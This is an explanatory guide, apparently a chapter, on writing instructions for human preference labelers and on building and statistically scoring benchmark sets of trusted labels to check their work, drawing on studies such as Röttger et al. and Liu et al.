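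Detailed instructions also show when the standard has changed. Workers labeling the InstructGPT training data put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the same output could win a comparison in training and lose it in evaluation. A developer who changes these priorities partway through a project should store the version of the instructions with every label, or the two standards will later look like disagreement between workers.

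### Whose standard the labels should reflect

How much the instructions should leave to workers' own judgment depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive annotation, the developer wants to learn what people think and encourages workers to give their own opinions. A researcher who studies views about hate speech needs this kind. In prescriptive annotation, the developer discourages personal opinion and wants everyone to apply one standard spelled out in the guidelines. A social media company needs this kind to enforce its content policy.

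To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the United Kingdom label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They chose posts on which three earlier labelers had split two to one. One group of 20 said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. A second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and had a link to detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

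| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The kappas imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so the first two agreement rates are less impressive than they look. Workers given the short definition did not agree measurably more than those who gave their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. "Abusive" was presumably as open to interpretation as "hateful".

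Workers had to open a link to read the detailed guidelines, so the large effect suggests that most workers in that group did. That is more than the reading experiments would lead one to expect. Pay of at least £16 an hour may have helped.

This is the best experimental evidence that detailed instructions can create a shared standard. However, the researchers measured whether workers agreed with one another, and workers can all misread instructions in the same way. A similar guide for preference labels would probably raise agreement by less, because comparing two chatbot answers involves several competing criteria, whereas these workers decided whether a post belonged in one category. Still, the short definition failed, which suggests that 100-word instructions may fail too unless they focus on decisions that workers would otherwise make differently.

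When workers disagree under a prescriptive approach, either some of them have misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. Under a descriptive approach, the disagreement may reflect a real difference in opinion or a mistake, and the developer cannot tell which from the labels alone.

Asking the same person twice gives some idea of how much of the variation in labels is noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. The instructions emphasized overall preference and did not present more personalized answers as more desirable. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again, and they preferred the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Since one person's preferences shift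 this much, a descriptive project should not read every disagreement between two workers as a difference in values.

Röttger and colleagues warn against failing to choose between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches, because the resulting labels neither record people's opinions clearly nor apply one standard consistently. But a developer can use different approaches for different criteria. The revised illustration is prescriptive about errors and completeness, while its third rule is descriptive because it lets workers choose the response they find easier to follow.

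### What unstated criteria leave to the worker

Workers have to use their own judgment when the instructions do not settle a conflict between criteria. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this discretion, by analogy with judicial discretion. It gives the example of a person who complains of tiredness and poor concentration. One response may be the most accurate, another may do more to calm the person, and a third may simply advise seeing a doctor. A worker who puts accuracy first will choose differently from one who puts reducing anxiety first, and the label will not record the reason for the choice.

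Their method takes a list of principles and asks which response each principle favors, allowing "neither" as an answer. A comparison then falls into one of three categories:

- Consensus: at least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other.
- Conflict: at least one principle favors each response.
- Indifference: no principle favors either response.

Workers have to use their own judgment unless the principles agree on which response is better. Adding principles tends to reduce indifference, where no principle favors either response, but creates more conflict between principles. Making principles more specific tends to reduce conflict but create more indifference. This is a good reason to give workers a few ranked criteria, since a longer, unranked list may leave them more conflicts to resolve on their own.

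Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public datasets, one of them Anthropic's harmlessness data. The principles conflicted in between 15% and 20% of comparisons. Where there was a consensus among the principles, the human labels in Anthropic's data went against it 28.9% of the time.

The researchers describe such labels as arbitrary, which seems too strong. Anthropic's workers had never seen these principles, and the researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to determine which response each principle favored. When they had other models choose the better response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices also went against the consensus of GPT-4o's verdicts in 9.3% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3's did in 15.6%. Some of the 28.9% may therefore reflect GPT-4o's own reading of the principles, a limitation that Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. The figure is better evidence that vague instructions leave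 a lot to workers' judgment than that workers judged badly.

One of their measures is directly useful in a pilot. For two principles c and c′, it gives the share of conflicts in which the label sides with c:

$$PS_{c>c'} = \frac{\text{conflicts between } c \text{ and } c' \text{ in which the label sides with } c}{\text{all conflicts between } c \text{ and } c'}$$

Suppose that ten workers each judge 20 comparisons in which one response is more accurate and the other more complete. If 110 of the 200 labels favor the more accurate response, the measure is 0.55, and the workers appear to be choosing almost at random. But the average would be the same if five of them had favored accuracy 90% of the time and the other five 20% of the time. In that case the two groups each have a clear view but disagree with each other, and one sentence added to the instructions could resolve the disagreement.

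### Guidelines in use in 2025 and 2026

Apple's guidelines for people who rate its digital assistant's answers run to 170 pages, according to Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines*, which is based on a leaked copy of version 3.3 dated January 27, 2025. Raters score responses on categories that include truthfulness, harmfulness and satisfaction. Apple had released version 3.1 on September 23, 2024, and version 3.2 on November 11, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025), so raters who started with version 3.1 had two revisions to learn in about four months.

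A later revision caused a public dispute. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarizes Politico's claim that Apple altered its rules on topics including vaccines and elections after Donald Trump's election. According to AppleInsider, about 200 people at Transperfect, a subcontractor in Barcelona, used the guidelines, which Apple updated in March 2025. Apple and Transperfect denied that any policy had changed. Because Apple had written its standard down instead of leaving these questions to workers' intuitions, there was a text that could be leaked, and outsiders could compare versions and argue about specific wording.

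Detailed rules can also lead workers to apply a bad standard consistently. Meta's staff and contractors had a document of more than 200 pages on acceptable chatbot behavior, according to a Reuters report quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The rules had allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children and to offer false medical information. Workers who followed them would have agreed that responses most people would find appalling were acceptable.

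NVIDIA took a more modest approach for its public datasets, adding rules for particular kinds of task to a general guide. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues asked workers comparing computer code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style. Workers comparing responses in languages other than English had to penalize those in the wrong language. Workers could search the web to check facts but not use language models.

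The reported agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. But the researchers had kept only the three labels that agreed best for each comparison and removed comparisons on which even those were far apart. The figure therefore measures agreement in the cleaned dataset and is weak evidence of how well the instructions worked.

The vendor may add its own instructions. Workers managed by Scale AI mostly rated one response "better" or "much better", while those managed by the translation company Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI had explicitly or implicitly trained its workers to give stronger judgments, though the difference may also have come from the prompts. A developer that uses more than one vendor should ask to see all of each vendor's training material, including any additions to the original guide.

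Workers' written reasons offer some evidence that they absorb a general instruction. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, workers were told to focus on the substance of responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style, and takes this as a sign that the guidance worked. It may have worked, but workers who know that style is not supposed to count also know not to mention it, and there was no comparison group without the guidance. A stronger test would show workers pairs of responses with the same content but different formatting, and record which they choose.

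### Choosing the length

The developer can treat a longer guide as an investment. Let T be the paid time a worker needs to learn it, and L the time that the worker will then spend labeling. Let q₀ be the share of labels that follow the intended standard with short instructions, and q₁ the share with the longer guide. If each comparison takes the same time either way, the longer guide yields more correct labels per paid hour when

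$$\frac{T}{L} < \frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_0}$$

Suppose that the guide raises the share of correct labels from 70% to 77%, an improvement of one-tenth. Workers then produce more correct labels per hour, counting the time spent reading the guide, if reading takes less than a tenth of the time spent labeling. For a worker who will do ten one-minute comparisons, the limit is one minute of reading, or about 240 words. At 300 words a page, a 170-page guide contains 51,000 words and takes about three and a half hours to read, so the same improvement would justify it only for someone who labels for at least 35 hours.

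Some projects easily meet that condition. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons at roughly ten minutes each, which is about 3,600 hours of work. If all 56 of their contractors took part equally, each spent about 64 hours on comparisons, enough to justify more than six hours of training if it improved their work by a tenth. But a few people did much of the work, so long training would have been very worthwhile for them and much less so for contractors who left early.

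How much a long guide can help depends on how difficult the task is. It will help little if a pilot shows that workers already agree on nearly every comparison for the right reasons, but it may help a great deal if they repeatedly disagree over conflicts that the developer cares about. The formula is slightly biased against long guides because it counts the correct labels gained but ignores the damage that wrong labels do in training. It also assumes that workers remember what they read, which becomes less likely as the guide gets longer.

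It depends above all on the developer paying workers to read the guide. If they have to study it in their own time, the developer should expect many of them to know only what appears on the labeling screen, and should write that text for workers who have read nothing else.

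## Building a benchmark set of trusted labels

Even when the instructions are clear, the developer needs to check whether workers follow them. Developers usually do this with a benchmark set, a collection of comparisons whose answers they already trust. Workers label these items, also called gold or golden questions, along with their ordinary work, and the developer measures how often they choose the trusted answer. Nakano and colleagues, for example, used about 100 tasks that they had labeled themselves.

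### Collecting and labeling the items

The benchmark items should come from the comparisons that workers will label. A set of trivia questions would mostly measure knowledge of trivia, and workers would soon notice that it differed from their usual tasks. A developer can draw a random sample from the project's queue, then add more tasks of any type the sample barely covers, such as coding or medical questions.

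Several researchers or experts should then label each item without seeing one another's choices or any existing label. If they talk first, a junior colleague may defer to a senior one, so that their labels reflect only one opinion. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) describes experts independently labeling 100 film and product reviews this way. When they compared results afterward, they had agreed on 79% of the reviews, and they recorded the other 21% as having no agreed label.

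Discussion is still useful for disputes that come from an oversight, such as when one expert missed that a response cites a nonexistent study. If both experts defend their choices after hearing each other's reasons, the item should be left out of the benchmark. A narrower question can prevent some disputes. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a set of comparisons about images and text, raised agreement among its experts by asking them to focus on major errors and omissions. Workers need the same rule in their instructions, or they will be marked wrong for breaking a rule they never saw.

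This process eliminates many comparisons. For *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students write criteria for judging responses and then label each pair independently. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid and another 15% because the labelers' preferences conflicted. At that rate, a developer who wants 100 benchmark items would need to start with at least 150.

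### What agreement among experts proves

Suppose three experts label comparisons that each have a right answer. Each expert finds it 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the items and wrong on 0.2³, or 0.8%. They therefore all agree on 52% of the items, and 98.5% of those labels are right. A majority vote would keep every item, but only 89.6% of the labels would be right. Discarding the roughly half of items on which the experts disagree is usually worth it, because a wrong label counts against every careful worker who is tested on that item.

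The calculation fails if the experts make the same mistakes. They may have had the same training, and a fluent response with an invented citation can fool all of them at once. Suppose that each expert is still right 80% of the time, but 10% of comparisons fool everyone and errors are independent only on the rest:

| Number of experts | Unanimous, independent errors | Of those, right | Unanimous, shared errors | Of those, right |
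|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 94.1% | 82% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 52% | 98.5% | 73% | 86.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 99.9% | 60% | 83.3% |

When experts share the same errors, they agree more often, but the labels they agree on are less often correct. Adding experts then makes the set slightly worse, because a larger panel discards more of the good items and still keeps every item that all the experts get wrong. The developer can't detect this problem from agreement rates. The developer has to vary the people and the methods, perhaps by asking one expert to check every factual claim against a source while the others judge the responses as a worker would.

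Agreement can also be accidental when a comparison has no right answer. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) assumes that labelers always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. If two labelers agree on 900 of 1,000 items, the 100 disagreements suggest that they also agreed by chance on about 100 other hard items. Roughly 11% of the agreed items would then be noise, and the paper puts the upper limit at 13.8% with 95% confidence. A third labeler would lower that limit to 7.7%. Kappa for the original two would be 0.8, which researchers usually consider good. Yet a perfectly careful worker would lose five or six percentage points on a benchmark made from their agreed labels, because the worker would differ from them by chance on about half of the hard items.

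In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 preference comparisons, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each comparison. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. In 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. This suggests that two matching labels are not enough to make an answer trustworthy. It doesn't prove that the groups had different standards, because independent errors would produce a figure of about 11% if each person were right 80% of the time.

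### Mixing the items into the job

The trusted answer should appear on each side about equally often. MultiPref's labels favor the second response by 1.78 to 1, so a worker who always chose it would match about 64% of them, excluding ties. Length needs similar attention, because if the longer response is right in 70% of the items, a worker can score 70% by always choosing it. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite earlier research showing that text classification programs often received inflated scores when they overused the same answer as the people who wrote the trusted labels.

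Screening questions should overrepresent rare types of task. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) used a pool of 1,032 sentences whose labels three experts agreed on, and 71% of them belonged to one category. If the questions had matched the pool, a participant could have scored 71% by always giving that answer. Instead, the best participants saw that category in 52% of their screening questions, and they saw the rarest category almost three times as often as it occurred in the pool.

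Benchmark items should look exactly like ordinary items and appear at unpredictable points. Projects differ in how many they use. In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024), workers who checked summaries for errors received one benchmark item for every four ordinary ones, which used a fifth of the labeling budget. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a cheaper rule of thumb, under which the number of benchmark items equals the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That gives ten benchmark items for a worker who does 100 comparisons and about 32 for one who does 1,000.

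If the pool of test items is small, workers will start to recognize them. Workers can also identify test items by comparing notes. Two workers who each see 32 items from a pool of 100 will have about ten in common. If every ordinary comparison goes to a single worker, any comparison that both remember is almost certainly a test. Sending some ordinary comparisons to several workers removes this clue and also gives the developer data on how often workers agree.

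Even so, the developer has to replace items over time. If an item's pass rate rises while its response time falls, that is a fairly good sign that it has leaked. Old items can also start to stand out because newer models write differently, and a change to the instructions can make a trusted answer wrong.

### Golden questions chosen by a reward model

It is expensive to have experts label hundreds of comparisons and then discard a third of them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the group that proposed the effort model, uses a reward model to find promising items first. It sets two criteria for these items. The answer should be highly certain, because a comparison on which informed people are evenly split can't reveal guessing. The item should also match the rest of the job in format and type of material,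 so that workers treat it the same way.

The reward model estimates the probability P that people would prefer one response, and the method ranks comparisons by how far P is from one half:

$$c = \left|P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The developer takes the comparisons with the highest c, ideally a few dozen to a hundred, and experts can then remove any that look doubtful. Liu and colleagues tested the ranking on six preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model's prediction matched the existing label for more than 90% of the comparisons in the most certain tenth. Two other reward models showed the same pattern. GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of the datasets, so the agreement there is with GPT-4 rather than with people.

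The researchers then paid 90 Prolific workers to label nine comparisons each by choosing the safer response. Two of the nine were golden questions, the two comparisons with the most certain reward model predictions. In one, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media. One response advised against it, and the other explained how. Half of the workers saw the golden questions unchanged, while the rest saw them with an added sentence announcing an attention check and naming the response to select. Workers in both groups earned a bonus if they got both golden questions right.

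Liu and colleagues scored everyone on the other seven comparisons. Among workers given unchanged golden questions, those who passed both averaged 92.2% and the rest averaged 81.1%, a gap of 11.1 points. Among workers given attention checks, the averages were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7.0 points.

The likely explanation is that a golden question takes the same work as an ordinary comparison. A worker can pass an attention check by scanning for a sentence that doesn't belong, then guess on the other questions. A golden question has no such sentence, so the reliable way to pass is to read both responses, and workers who do that for the two golden questions probably do it for the other seven comparisons as well.

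The attention checks may also have failed some careful workers. The researchers put the added sentence in the user's message to the chatbot, and in the version they printed, the sentence in the question about the ex called for the harmful response. A worker who read it as part of the prompt could have failed by picking the safer response, as the main instructions required. That would narrow the gap for reasons that have little to do with attention checks in general.

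The experiment is also too small to show that golden questions work better. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, which is less than a third of one question per worker. Chance would typically move this difference by about five points even if half the workers in each group had failed, and by more if the split were uneven. Two golden questions are also a weak test of any individual, since a worker who guesses at random will pass both a quarter of the time.

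The seven scored comparisons were also fairly clear, because the researchers had selected ones for which a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 90%. The filter still let in some doubtful cases, such as one about shaming a political opponent in a debate, where both responses suggested tactics. The experiment suggests that workers who get obvious comparisons right also do well on other fairly obvious ones, but it did not test their judgment on close choices.

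### Clear items and close calls

The effort model explains why clear items are so good at detecting guesswork. A careful worker matches the trusted answer 45 percentage points more often than a guesser when 95% of careful readers prefer that answer, but only ten points more often when 60% do. The number of items needed to tell the two workers apart grows with the inverse square of this difference, so it would take at least 20 times as many items with 60% agreement.

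A worker can read every word and still judge poorly. Someone who rewards confident falsehoods will reject a response that explains how to harass an ex, then choose the wrong medical answer because it sounds more authoritative. This worker would get a perfect score on a benchmark of obvious cases. Very clear items also stop being informative once everyone passes them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied how 114 models answered 20,986 test items, and first removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer.

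A benchmark set can be made harder with comparisons that take work to judge but have a definite answer. For example, one of two explanations of a tax rule may use the wrong rate in its fourth paragraph. Close calls that depend on taste, such as the choice between a short answer and a long one, make the trusted labels doubtful because even a panel of experts can't settle them. Careful workers then lose points for reasonable choices.

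Problems with checkable solutions are one source of such items. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* used five existing tests in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. It collected 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts and marked every response as correct or incorrect. Pairing a correct response with a plausible incorrect one gives a comparison that is hard to judge but whose right answer is certain. This suits projects that already include technical questions. A calculus problem among requests for holiday plans would be too conspicuous, and many workers could not solve it.

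The instructions are another source of trusted labels, because they can settle cases people would otherwise disagree on. Without a rule, readers might well disagree about whether a complete answer with a small slip is better than a flawless answer that leaves something out. Under the revised example in the previous section, the more complete answer is better. A worker who labels the clear items correctly but keeps missing items like this one has probably skipped the rule or misunderstood it. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman similarly recommend keeping hard cases in linguistic data out of the benchmark until the theory has improved enough to settle them.

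Such items are difficult to find automatically. Looking for comparisons on which workers disagree will miss those where they agree on a wrong answer. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) measured the difficulty of passages in medical texts by how far crowdworkers' labels differed from experts'. This measure had a correlation of only about 0.3 with agreement among the workers. A developer also can't assume that a strong model's answer will clearly beat a weak one's. In MultiPref, Jha found that the majority labels of experts and crowdworkers differed for 48% of comparisons between closely matched models and 51% of those between the most unequal ones.

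A benchmark can contain both clear and hard items as long as the developer scores them separately. A worker who gets 95% of the clear items right but only 60% of the ones that depend on a rule needs a better explanation of the rule. A worker who gets 60% of the clear items right is probably guessing, but the two workers could have similar averages over the whole set.

### When the trusted label is wrong

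Using public collections of comparisons can save work, but their labels contain errors. Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks used to test models. They flagged a label as suspicious if more capable models were less likely to choose the official answer, which happened for 874 items. GPT-5.4 weighed the verdicts of several strong models and rated 81% of the flagged labels as wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the rest.

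Many of the errors came from mechanical rules. An automatic judge had apparently favored a wordy answer about Japanese business etiquette that said women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors had carried over from older datasets into newer ones, and some items had no single best answer.

Items constructed to be hard can also have questionable labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether reward models can detect subtle differences and resist stylistic bias. Some RM-Bench items pair a correct but very short response with a detailed one containing a deliberate flaw, and Land and Bikel found that the shortness could be the worse fault. Anyone who makes benchmark items by planting errors in good responses should have people check that the damaged response really is worse.

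A recheck of RewardBench, another of the seven benchmarks, was much more favorable. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three senior doctoral students each relabeled the same 50 items, drawn from those that the study's ten best reward models most often got wrong. Their majority verdict matched the official label on 98% of the items. This result is compatible with the less favorable one if those reward models were too weak for the items. Failure by ten similar models is much weaker evidence of a wrong label than more capable models doing worse than weaker ones.

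*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) also audited the human labels in Anthropic's preference data, which Bai and colleagues collected. It screened the 8,552 comparisons in the test portion for labels that conflicted with similar examples, then had AI models judge the suspicious ones. Models with alignment training disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the errors that the judges confirmed, and on 87% to 95% of those that judges from three model families all confirmed. These figures do not measure how common errors are, because the judges examined only the suspicious comparisons. AI models may also share mistakes. Still, a developer who copied items from this dataset without relabeling them would probably copy some wrong labels.

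A developer can apply Land and Bikel's reasoning to workers by calculating, for each benchmark item, the correlation between getting it right and scoring well on the other items. If the best workers miss an item more often than the worst, the developer should recheck its label. In Land and Bikel's data, this simple correlation was as accurate as their full method for the 100 most suspicious items but less accurate for the top 200.

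### The risk of letting a reward model choose

Selection by a reward model can introduce its own errors, because a model may be certain about comparisons on which people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same measure of certainty, the distance of P from one half, on comparisons with several human labels. The score was how often the measure rated a comparison on which people disagreed as less certain than one on which they agreed. Standard reward models scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. When most people had called a comparison a tie, the model that Liu and colleagues used to select golden questions still gave one response an average probability of 0.76, compared with 0.84 when people agreed on a winner.

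These averages cover ordinary comparisons, whereas Liu and colleagues use only the most extreme ones. If the reward model matches more than 90% of the labels on those, most of the items must have fairly clear answers. But its accuracy would still be 90% if a fifth of the items were evenly split and it matched every label on the rest, so quite a few of the golden questions could be bad.

Using several models may not help much. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight image classifiers with human labelers. All eight agreed on 83.5% of the images, and those images covered the full range of human disagreement. Results may differ for text, but when models have learned from similar data, their agreement may reflect what they learned rather than a clear right answer, as it may for experts with the same training.

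Reward models may also have learned wrong labels. Land and Bikel found one, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, that chose the official answer on 78% of mislabeled items, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. A model like this could select a wrong label with high confidence, and careful workers would then fail that item.

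A related problem affects public benchmarks. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 decided some of the answers in RewardBench, so the benchmark favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. In a labeling project, golden questions selected by a model would similarly favor workers who share that model's preferences, or who paste each comparison into a chatbot that shares them. Their labels would then be used to train the next reward model, which might be used to choose the next set of golden questions.

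The best protection is to treat the reward model's list as candidates for the benchmark and have experts label them without seeing which response the model scored higher. The benchmark should also include randomly drawn comparisons on which the experts agreed but the model gave the two responses similar scores.

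## Scoring a worker against the benchmark

The obvious score for a worker is accuracy, the share of benchmark items on which the worker chose the trusted answer. A worker who gets 15 of 20 items right and one who gets 75 of 100 right both score 75%. But the developer wants to know how often each would be right over many similar comparisons, and 20 items give only a rough estimate.

### How far luck can move a score

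A confidence interval shows which long-run accuracies are reasonably compatible with a score. For a worker who gets a share a of n items right, the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is

$$\frac{a+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95% interval. If a developer calculated such intervals for many workers, about 95% of the intervals would contain the worker's true accuracy.

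| Items right | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 71% to 79% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

A worker who gets 15 of 20 items right could be little better than a coin flip or nearly as good as an expert. Halving the width of the confidence interval around that score takes about four times as many items.

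Introductory courses usually teach a simpler formula, a ± 1.96√(a(1−a)/n), which works badly here. For a worker who gets 20 of 20 right, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the worker's true accuracy were certain to be 100%. For 19 of 20, the upper limit is above 104%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated language model scores, which pose the same statistical problem as worker scores. Even with 100 items, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well at every sample size, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for small sets of right-or-wrong answers.

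Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, prefer an exact interval, which is wider than necessary but never falls short of its stated confidence level. For 15 correct answers out of 20, the usual exact interval runs from 51% to 91%. Avoiding the simple formula matters much more than choosing between the other two methods.

These intervals all assume that items are independent, so the developer should avoid drawing several from the same conversation. If 20 items come from five conversations, four from each, a worker who misunderstands what one user wants may get all four of that conversation's comparisons wrong. In the extreme case, the 20 items contain only as much information as five. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped questions also fails in small samples.

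### Why short tests rank workers badly

Suppose 50 workers each label 20 benchmark items, and each worker has a true accuracy of 75%. By luck alone, the highest scorer will typically get 19 right and the lowest 10 or 11. A leaderboard would show scores from about 50% to 95%, and the workers would appear to differ greatly in accuracy.

Real differences between workers are also easy to miss. If one worker's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 70%, the weaker worker will score higher nearly one time in five on 20 items, and about one time in 25 on 100 items. Giving both workers the same items helps a little, because neither can get an easier set by chance.

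Some websites rank products by the lower end of the interval, so that a product with a few good reviews doesn't outrank one with a long record. This rule would put the worker with 75 of 100 (a lower limit of 66%) well above the one with 15 of 20 (53%), although they differ only in how many items they have seen. The rule suits a developer who wants to give difficult work only to people with a proven record. It would be a poor way to decide whom to drop, because it ranks new workers lower just for having seen fewer items.

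### Breaking the score down

An overall score can hide a weakness in one type of task. A worker who scores 75% might get 90% of the writing comparisons right and 50% of the medical ones. The developer should then keep the worker but stop sending them medical comparisons. But 100 items divided evenly among five types leave only 20 of each, with intervals as wide as those above. A worker whose true accuracy is 75% on every type has about a 4% chance of scoring 55% or less on any one type, and a 19% chance of doing so on at least one. A low score on one type is therefore a reason to give the worker more items of that type before drawing a conclusion.

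A worker's error rate can also depend on which answer is correct. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, developed confidence intervals for crowdworkers' error rates that allow a worker to have different biases on positive and negative tasks. The equivalent in preference labeling is to calculate accuracy separately for items whose trusted answer appears first and items where it appears second. A worker who always picks the first response scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. If the groups are the same size, that worker's overall score is 50%, about the same as that of a worker who flips a coin and scores about 50% on each group.

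Milder cases are more common and harder to spot. Suppose that a worker picks the first response by default in a share b of comparisons and judges the rest with accuracy a. The two scores are then

$$\text{first response right: } b+(1-b)a \qquad\quad \text{second response right: } (1-b)a$$

The difference between them is b. If a worker gets 45 of 50 right when the trusted answer is first and 30 of 50 when it is second, the gap is 30 percentage points. This worker seems to choose the first response automatically in about 30% of comparisons and to be right in about 86% of the others. The margin of error on the gap is about 16 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

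Smaller biases will not show up in one worker's results but may show up across a whole project. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second response won 41.6% of tasks and the first won 36.5%. The researchers suggested that workers might have remembered the later response better, or that stronger models might have written more of the second responses. Pooling all workers' results on a benchmark where the correct answer is first as often as it is second would separate these explanations, because any remaining gap would have to come from the workers.

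Another way to find position bias is to show a pair again in reverse order. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did this with 15 pairs for each person and calculated the share of choices that showed bias. A worker who chooses at random will also pick the same side both times in about half of the pairs, so the developer has to check whether those choices favor one side.

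The developer can test for length bias the same way, by comparing a worker's accuracy on items where the longer response is right with their accuracy on items where the shorter one is. This test needs the trusted answers because the longer response is sometimes better. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), people comparing responses in several languages slightly preferred the longer one, and this preference grew with the difference in length, up to about 100 words. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people judging the relevance of Hindi responses preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. They may have been rewarding length, or the longer responses may have been more relevant. If the shorter response is right on half of a benchmark's items, a worker who always chooses the longer one will get that half wrong.

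### When the benchmark is uncertain too

If the trusted label is one expert's opinion on a close comparison, a careful worker will often disagree with it. The scoring described so far counts that disagreement as the worker's mistake. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the effort model, extend that model to cover this case.

As before, p is the share of careful workers who would prefer response A in a comparison, and η is the worker's effort rate. Let pₑ be the probability that the expert would prefer A. If the worker and the expert choose independently, the probability that they agree is

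$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The formula becomes easier to use with a single number for how strongly expert and worker opinion coincide, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$c = \text{average of } 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1+c\eta}{2}$$

If workers and experts are all certain and favor the same response, c is 1. It is 0 if either group is evenly split, and negative if the two groups lean in opposite directions. When 85% of careful workers and 85% of experts favor the same response in every comparison, c is about 0.5.

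At that value, a fully careful worker agrees with the expert only 75% of the time, just 25 percentage points more than a worker who guesses. A worker who agrees 70% of the time looks mediocre but has an effort rate of (2 × 0.70 − 1)/0.5, or 0.8.

Because that range is so narrow, small errors in measuring agreement become large errors in the effort rate. The standard error of the estimated effort rate, which is the typical size of its error from chance, is

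$$\text{SE}(\hat\eta) = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2\eta^2}}{c\sqrt{n}}$$

For c = 0.5, η = 0.8 and 100 items, this is about 0.18. Converting the Wilson interval for 70 of 100 gives an effort rate from 0.42 to 1, so after 100 expert judgments the developer can't tell whether this worker guesses more than half of the time or never.

| c | Agreement, fully careful worker | Agreement, effort rate of 0.8 | Items for a standard error of 0.1 |
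|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 86% | about 60 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 78% | about 140 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 70% | about 340 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 62% | about 1,050 |

Increasing c is thus usually a better use of effort than adding items. A benchmark of clear comparisons that several experts agreed on will have a much higher c than one expert's labels on a random sample of the worker's output.

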